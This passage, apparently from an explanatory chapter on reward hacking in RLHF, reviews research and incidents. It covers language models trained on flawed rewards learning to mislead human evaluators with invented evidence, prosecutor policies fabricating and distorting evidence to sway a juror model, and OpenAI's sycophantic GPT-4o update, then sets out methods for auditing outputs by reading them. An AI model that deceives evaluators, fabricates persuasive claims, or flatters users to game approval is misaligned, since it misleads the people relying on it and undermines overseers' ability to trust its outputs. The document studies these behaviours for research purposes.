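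Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task.

| Reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
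| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate. To make the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on programming. With the task-specific reward, the readers' verdicts were less accurate than random guessing.

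A short formula shows why approval can't stand in for correctness:

approval rate = c·t + (1 − c)·f

Here c is the share of outputs that are correct, t is the share of correct outputs that people approve, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that people approve. Suppose half the outputs are correct and people approve 70 per cent of those. If f rises from 0.4 to 0.6, approval rises from 55 to 65 per cent, although no output has improved. Someone who sees only the approval rate can't distinguish this from a rise in c.

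The evaluators were as careful after the model was trained as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs and the evaluators' explanations, and found that both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing. In one example, the trained version backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained version's arguments were also more consistent. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending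 the other, which made its errors easy to notice.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own simple tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the official tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but a single test was usually enough to expose mistakes like the ones it made.

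As a control, the researchers also trained policies directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

### What the reading models could not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), dispute that Wen and colleagues used a standard set-up. When they reran the study's code on the reading task, the trained policies almost always gave the same letter, either A or B, whatever the question. The published starting model already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

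Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. A policy that answers the remaining questions perfectly and guesses the others would get only about 56 per cent right on average. This is a rough limit, since some wrong answers may look implausible even without the story.

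The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy often could not find the correct answer, and the reward models could reward its arguments for sounding right but had no way to check them.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model. The stories were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward rose too. In their rerun of the original set-up, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly.

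In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall, so changing the model or instructions was enough to remove reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. Their experiment therefore does not fully support their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

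That definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed, which can happen without any fall in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues did not run a human study, so they could not tell whether the policies in the new runs misled people. They reran one of the three settings on a small academic budget, and each run took about three days on eight specialised processors.

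They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task. The code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35 per cent of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may encourage dense code, which could account for some of the loss of readability. They did not retrain the programming model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result.

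### The reply and what remains

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They wanted to simulate supervision by people who do not have time to check a long article, and earlier experiments had also used judges with limited access to the text. They had not instructed the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded it for deceiving people. They added that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts as the largest laboratories do.

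Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. They also object that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table does leave the story out of the reward models' inputs, but it leaves it out of the policy's inputs too, so a reader could hardly have learned from the table what each model saw.

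The two sides also disagree about what counts as "unintended". Wen and colleagues apply the word to any deception that nobody asked for, even when the reward is known to be flawed. Their critics argue that using a reward that can't detect correctness is close to asking for persuasion, whatever the experimenters had in mind. The critics still accept the general risk, and note that it has already occurred in products trained on user feedback.

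The evaluators, unlike the reward models, had the full passage, but they had only three minutes. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens. Training on a reward that did not take the facts into account produced arguments that also persuaded people who were too rushed to check the facts. This finding matters wherever raters judge long or technical texts in a few minutes.

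The reading results no longer support the claim that ordinary training has this effect. Giving the policy and the reward model the text they need may produce a more accurate model, as it did in the rerun. The increases of about 24 points came from one unusual set-up and do not show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The programming result is the stronger of the two. Two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward depended on running the program, so it partly measured correctness. The result's weakness is that the researchers wrote the reward to imitate the evaluators' habits, and a reward model trained on programmers' actual verdicts might have had different flaws. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with longer inputs.

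### Training a model to change a listener's mind

Approval is a belief about a text, so a reward based on approval is partly a reward for changing beliefs. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, made this the explicit goal in a study from October 2026. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. The policy played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A second language model played a juror and reported a probability of guilt after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

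final probability of guilt − starting probability of guilt

The prosecutor had instructions to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty. The juror could not see the list of evidence, so it could not directly tell real items from invented ones.

The researchers trained policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters for 100 steps. The juror started at a 0.1 probability of guilt, so the largest possible shift towards guilt was 0.9. The average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller policy and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The policies also distorted real evidence and told the juror outright what to believe more often. They invented more claims even in two situations they had not been trained on, one about selling a house and the other about nutrition advice.

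The researchers compared tactics across 8,800 trials with various instructions, adjusting for how hard each case was. Distorting evidence, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger shift, but so were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between them, so training could reinforce whichever the policy produced first.

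Some of these inventions may be mistakes that training happened to reward, rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the policies whether particular invented claims were true, while showing them the evidence. As training went on, the policies accepted more of the same false claims, and they did worse when asked in the middle of the trial. But extra training that made the policies almost perfect at recognising invented claims hardly reduced their use of misleading or coercive tactics.

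Subtracting a penalty from the reward each time a policy used such a tactic worked better. It cut the average number of these tactics per trial by more than half, but the policies became less persuasive than those trained without it. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced false and distorted claims.

No people took part, and the same language model played the juror and counted the misleading tactics, so the study can't show how many real jurors would have believed the prosecutor. It does avoid one weakness of the reading experiment, because the policy had all the evidence it needed to argue honestly and still learned to invent more evidence. The juror was the one who lacked information, like a rater who judges claims about a document without having read it.

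### Experts and crowd workers

If raters miss errors because they lack knowledge, better-qualified raters should judge the same text differently. Translation is a good place to test this, since a rater who can't read the original is unlikely to notice when a fluent sentence gets its meaning wrong.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-examine leading entries from the 2020 WMT competition in two language pairs. The translators saw whole documents and marked each error with its type and severity, rather than giving an overall impression. The scoring scheme deducted five points for a typical major error and one for a typical minor error. A quick reader might well prefer a smooth translation that drops the word "not" to a clumsy but faithful one with three small slips, but such a scheme would deduct five points from the smooth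 translation and only three from the clumsy one.

The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order from the crowd workers who had rated them for the competition, and clearly placed human translations above machine ones. Some automatic neural metrics matched the professionals' scores better than the crowd workers did. One likely reason is that a metric scores every sentence by the same standard, while individual crowd ratings contain many random errors.

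Shu and colleagues found no clear loss of translation quality after training on BLEURT, but they relied mainly on crowd workers who did not have to know the source language. Professionals might have found a loss or a gain that those workers could not see.

Expert raters still need time and information. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew the language well and could run the code, but they approved nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training.

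### Three different measurements

A quick preference records which text someone chooses after a short look. That choice depends heavily on qualities people notice immediately, such as fluency, confidence and, as earlier sections showed, length. Developers can collect tens of thousands of these preferences, so they train most reward models on them.

A considered judgement comes from someone who has the source, enough time and relevant knowledge, and can give reasons. Such judgements may still differ, because one reader may value brevity and another completeness.

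Whether a program handles an input, or a summary contradicts its article, does not depend on anyone's opinion. But researchers can only measure correctness through some procedure, which can be wrong. In the reading task, the "correct" answer was the one that three to five people had chosen without a time limit, which is itself a considered judgement. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, which might have missed a fault.

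Ziegler and colleagues' project judged summaries in three reasonable ways, but each measured something different and they gave different results. The labellers, judging quickly, preferred the copied summaries, while the researchers, after more consideration, preferred the human-written references. The count of accurate summaries was higher for copying than for the other trained models, but it could not show whether a summary had captured the point of the article.

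Collecting more quick preferences does not turn them into considered judgements. A majority vote is more reliable than a single evaluator only if each evaluator is right more often than wrong, and training a policy on their approval can make them wrong more often than right. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved wrong answers 41 per cent of the time before training with the task-specific reward and 65 per cent of the time after it. If nine evaluators err independently at these rates, a majority will approve a wrong answer 29 per cent of the time before training and 83 per cent of the time after it.

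The right measurement depends on the text. A quick preference may be close to what the writer of a joke wants to know, but a reader's approval of advice about a drug dose is worth little if the dose is wrong. Many texts need more than one measurement, since a story can please at first and seem empty when reread, and an accurate explanation can be too confusing to use. OpenAI suggested in 2019 that labellers might describe what is wrong with a summary, or correct it, instead of only choosing between two. People who disagree about which fault matters most may still agree that both are present.

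## How to study the outputs by reading them

A score measures what its designers chose to count, or what a model learned from raters' choices, so a reader can notice faults that it misses. Readers found the truncated endings that helped Paulus and colleagues' summariser get a high ROUGE score, and the invented rules behind the refusals that a gold judge had marked highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

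On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, which flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's tests.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

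Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product with real users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

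Expert testers also talked with the model. Some worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to release it because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed something its other tests could not detect.

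The A/B test was a weak check because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had also encouraged, so a model that learns to please people will do well on both the test and the reward.

OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt, then restored the earlier version of the model. It also changed its release process so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

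The episode is easier to judge in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers objected, or how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. The newsletter Interconnects AI points out that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad, and that OpenAI had something like hundreds of other signals to consider. When testers report only that something feels off, the people making the decision can't look for a specific fault or weigh how often it occurs against the update's benefits. If the testers had marked flattery in 40 of 200 conversations, compared with 10 of 200 for the old model, their objection would have been much harder to set aside.

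### Goblins

In a later case, an impression led to a count and then to a cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no failed evaluation or sudden change in a training statistic revealed the habit.

In November 2025 users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

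After GPT-5.4 appeared, OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so responses with this setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses without it.

OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare texts with and without the creature words, all written by the model for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for a nerdy style tended to be higher for texts with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for texts without them.

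The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. According to OpenAI, this happened because texts written by the model, including some that mentioned goblins, became training examples for later stages. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy setting.

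The evidence that the reward favoured these words is good, because OpenAI compared answers to the same problems. How the habit spread is less certain, since several stages of training could have contributed. Nobody could have learned any of this from the reward curve, because mentioning goblins helped raise the reward.

### Choosing the texts

OpenAI's testers and users came across these faults while using the models. In a qualitative human study, researchers plan the reading in advance so that they can list the faults and estimate how common each one is.

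To see how reinforcement learning has changed a summariser, a developer can save the policy before training and at four later points, then give all five versions the same 100 prompts. Because the prompts are the same, differences between versions can't come from some prompts being harder. A random sample of outputs from each version shows what a user would typically receive.

Readers also need texts from different reward levels, especially the highest, because exploits are likely to appear there before they become common. Reading several texts for the same prompt side by side can reveal a loss of variety that no single text would show.

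The fault rate among the top-scoring outputs isn't a direct estimate of the overall rate. If 30 per cent of the highest-scoring tenth contain a fault and 2 per cent of the rest do, the overall rate is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2, or 4.8 per cent.

The choice of which texts to read can change the result. *Better than Random* (2024) warns that different random samples are likely to produce different rankings of the same systems, and reports that up to 39.3 per cent of the papers it examined did not explain how they had chosen texts for human evaluation. Publishing the list of chosen texts lets others check the selection and read the same texts.

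### From readers' notes to categories

Readers should not know which version of the model wrote a text or what reward it received, and they should see the texts in random order. They may still be able to guess the version if training has changed the style. For example, a reader who notices that some summaries are twice as long as others may guess which ones came from a later version.

Each reader first describes any faults in their own words and marks the relevant passages, because rating first would direct their attention to the qualities listed on the form. The reader then rates accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality separately, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did. The ratings show roughly where a text is weak, but the notes are needed to identify the fault, since a low coherence rating could mean a missing ending, a contradiction or the same sentence three times.

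Next, the researchers group similar notes into categories. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), for example, grouped writers' criticisms of AI prose such as "too wordy", "ornamental", "overwrought" and "mixed metaphor" under "purple prose". Its other categories include clichés and unnecessary exposition. Each category needs a definition clear enough for somebody else to apply.

A second reader then applies the categories to the same texts without seeing the first reader's marks. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* to study how researchers report human evaluations. Two of them independently coded five papers in each of four rounds, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They then trained three more people on ten papers and tested them on five others. On yes-or-no questions, the new readers agreed with the lead researchers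 81 per cent of the time.

Raw agreement can mislead when a fault is rare, because two readers who rarely mark it will agree on most texts. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this with the same formula as the corrected agreement in the previous section, except that the chance level depends on how often each reader marks the fault, not on the number of options.

Suppose two readers each mark a fault in 10 of 100 texts, but only 5 of the texts are the same. They agree on 90 texts, including 85 that neither marked. If they had marked 10 texts each at random, they would have been expected to agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82 per cent, so κ is only 0.44. Mei and colleagues' 81 per cent corresponds to a κ of 0.51.

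A low κ may mean that the definition is vague, that one reader is missing cases, or that the two readers have different tastes. They can usually find out which by discussing the passages they disagreed on.

### How much a count can show

For a comparison between two versions, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval for the true win rate is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed share of wins and n is the number of comparisons. With 60 wins in 100, the interval is 0.60 ± 0.096, or about 50 to 70 per cent. The new version may be much better, or hardly better at all.

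If readers find no example of a fault in n texts, the fault may still exist. The largest plausible rate is the one that would leave a sample without any examples 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A reader who finds no faults in 100 texts can't rule out a fault rate of about 3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 faulty answers a day in a product that writes a million.

If a fault occurs in a proportion p of texts, the chance of seeing it at least once in a random sample of n texts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in 2 per cent of texts and a sample of 100, the chance is about 0.87.

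| Texts or comparisons | 95% interval if 60% are wins | Highest plausible rate if no fault appears | Chance of seeing a 2% fault at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46–74% | 5.8% | 64% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 3.0% | 87% |
| 300 | 54–66% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 57–63% | 0.3% | almost 100% |

A hundred texts are enough to discover most common faults but too few to measure small changes in how often they occur. If a fault appears in 2 of 100 early texts and 8 of 100 late ones, a difference at least that big would arise by chance about one time in ten with no change in its true rate.

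These figures assume that the texts are independent. If 100 comparisons come from 20 prompts with five texts each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, they carry about as much information as 45 independent comparisons. The interval around 60 per cent then widens to 46–74 per cent. Having more people read the same texts makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't increase the number of texts in the sample.

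If readers' notes produce 40 categories, about two of them could differ between early and late texts at the usual 5 per cent significance level even if training had changed nothing. Researchers can guard against this by using one set of texts to find the categories and a new set to count how often each one appears.

### Experts who read trained models' writing

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a method for tasks without checkable answers, had a fairly large human evaluation. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter model, one from before training and one from after. The order within each pair was random, and the annotators chose the better response on seven criteria, including overall preference. They preferred the trained model 70.5 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8 per cent of comparisons. They would have all agreed only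 about 38 per cent of the time if each had independently picked the trained model at that rate, so they were responding to real differences between the texts.

This is good evidence that the trained model usually wrote better responses than the original. It is weaker evidence about new faults, because comparing responses on seven fixed criteria doesn't reveal faults outside those criteria, and a response can win a comparison despite a habit that becomes tiresome when repeated across fifty responses.

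*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) studies a task in which a model writes a missing section of a research paper. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 first compared model-written sections with the published ones, and preferred the model-written sections between 63.5 and 84.6 per cent of the time. When sections were scored with rubrics written by a language model, the model-written ones always scored higher. The rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so they rewarded a section for repeating the whole paper and penalised the human writer for leaving things out.

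The researchers then had another language model revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the published sections scored higher than the generated ones. They used the new rubrics as the reward when training a 27-billion-parameter model. They trained a second version to continue stories by acclaimed authors.

In blind comparisons with the starting model, readers preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. The exact 95 per cent interval for the win rate is 65 to 99 per cent for paper sections and 75 to nearly 100 per cent for stories, so even samples this small can show a large preference.

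The main weakness is that the readers were the researchers. They read sections about their own papers, so they were well qualified to judge the content, but they also knew what the rubrics were meant to reward. They described the starting model's sections as miniature versions of the whole paper with too many details, which the revised rubrics penalised. In the stories, they disliked stock similes such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". Readers who had never seen the rubrics might have noticed different faults. Li and colleagues call both studies small and preliminary.

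Expert readers and language-model judges also disagree about longer scholarly writing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems, and experts ranked the human drafts first. But an automated judge gave the human drafts 310 points for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on a rating scale like the one used for chess players. The judge was more useful on coverage, where its ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'. A program can check whether a review includes the expected papers more easily than whether it shows an understanding of them.

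### Aids that choose what to read

Nobody can read every text from a training run, so researchers use programs to pick out suspicious ones. The Evaluator Stress Test, published in 2026, changes features such as formatting while trying to preserve the content, then checks for scores that depend on those features. On language-model tasks it had a precision of 74.2 per cent and a recall of 78.6 per cent, so for every 100 real cases it would find about 79, miss about 21 and raise about 27 false alarms.

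Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If half of the texts in a test set are real cases, the figures imply that the method wrongly flags 27 per cent of the sound texts. With the same error rates, precision would be only about 13 per cent in a training run where 5 per cent of the texts are real cases, and readers would spend most of their time on false alarms.

Any such test also depends on which features its designers vary. A test that varies headings and length would not detect mentions of goblins. Comparing early outputs with late ones, as the auditing agent for planted biases did, doesn't require choosing features in advance, but it can miss a fault that was already common at the start.

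Simple counts can also show where to look. When Li and colleagues trained their story model, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 on a scale where the human authors' text scored 10. But its average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 for the human authors, and it used about half as many paragraphs as they did. When the researchers added a reward for matching such features of the human text, the average sentence shortened to 19.7 words but the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the score could not show the difference. Somebody still has to read the long sentences, because counting words doesn't show whether they spoil the story.

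A language model could do the reading instead, but it may share the faults of the judge that supplied the reward. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes an experiment by Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig rewrote three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain in increasingly far-fetched versions, adding bodily references, technical jargon and film-noir atmosphere. OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 consistently rated nonsense higher for literary quality, even when they reasoned first. One highly rated passage ended with "Photons whispering prayers". Heilig had published a similar test in August 2025 and later saw GPT recognise some of its phrases as a "literary experiment", so test phrases may stop being useful for testing once they are published.

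Readers can estimate what any aid missed by reading a random sample of the texts it did not flag. If it flags 200 of 2,000 texts, and readers find a fault in 5 of 100 drawn at random from the other 1,800, it has probably missed about 90 faulty texts.

### Cost and readers' taste

Reading is too slow to replace the reward, since a training run may need millions of scores. If two readers each spend six minutes per text on 300 texts, the reading takes them 60 hours between them, before anyone groups the notes or discusses disagreements. But a developer needs it at only a few points in a run, and 50 texts from the latest version may be enough to decide whether to look further.

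Readers' taste is a more serious difficulty, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon found in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked AI models and writers with postgraduate degrees in creative writing to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them.

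When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the published odds ratios imply that the trained readers preferred the AI's writing about 27 per cent of the time and the general readers about 57 per cent. The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well (κ = 0.41), and the general readers hardly at all (κ = 0.08). After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the trained readers preferred the AI's writing 58 per cent of the time and the general readers 70 per cent.

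The experiment shows that a single figure for "human preference" can mislead, although it did not test reinforcement learning. A developer who asked only general readers about the prompted excerpts would have concluded that the AI wrote better than the professionals. Reporting the groups separately lets the developer decide whose judgement matters for the product.

The study also found that trained readers disliked prompted excerpts that a detection program recognised as AI writing, but the features of style that the researchers could measure, mainly the density of clichés, accounted for only 16.4 per cent of this effect. Readers may dislike a text mostly for reasons that no category captures, so their overall judgement is still needed alongside counts of listed faults.

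### Whether another team would find the same

Human evaluations have a poor record of reproducibility. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Belz, Thomson and colleagues on the problem. According to one of them, missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws make it impossible to assess whether earlier evaluations are reproducible. *Natural Language Generation* (2025) also points to poor reporting, but adds that text quality may be inherently hard to quantify.

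Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. Among the papers that gave these numbers, the typical one had three readers and 170 samples. Only about half of the papers included the readers' instructions, 46 per cent reported how much the readers agreed, and 9 per cent reported statistical measures. More than half gave seven or fewer of 20 details that another team might need, even though the count was lenient and gave credit for any mention of a detail.

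None of the 284 papers calculated in advance how many texts it needed. A standard calculation gives about 195 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent, and about 780 for one of 55 per cent. A typical study with 170 samples would therefore usually miss a small improvement, and a second study of the same size could easily produce a different result even if neither team made a mistake.

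Researchers are also reading outputs less. By the study's automatic count, the share of papers on long generated text that included a human evaluation fell from 61 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025. More of these papers now use human ratings to check an LLM judge, and that check is only as reliable as those ratings.

A reading study is easier to check when readers mark passages and write notes instead of only giving ratings. Another team can't do much with a summary's rating of 4 out of 7, but if the reader marked a sentence as an invented detail, the team can check whether the article supports it.

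### Faults that readers miss

Some texts are too difficult for their readers to judge. The raters described in the previous section had three minutes for a long passage and approved many wrong answers. Asking them to write notes would not have given them time to find the evidence. Readers of such texts need to know the subject and have the source, enough time and the option of answering "could not check".

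If readers notice a fault only half the time it is present, finding none in 100 texts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if they always noticed it.

If two people read the same outputs independently, their lists of faulty texts can be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose the first reader finds 12 faulty texts, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 12, so the second reader's 10 are probably about half of all the faulty texts, which would make the total 20. Together the readers found 16, so about 4 remain. But if both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, more than 4 remain.

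Researchers can also plant known errors in some of the texts. If readers find 12 of 20, they detect about 60 per cent of errors of that kind. They may do much worse on errors that training has made convincing, because the planted errors were not selected to win approval.
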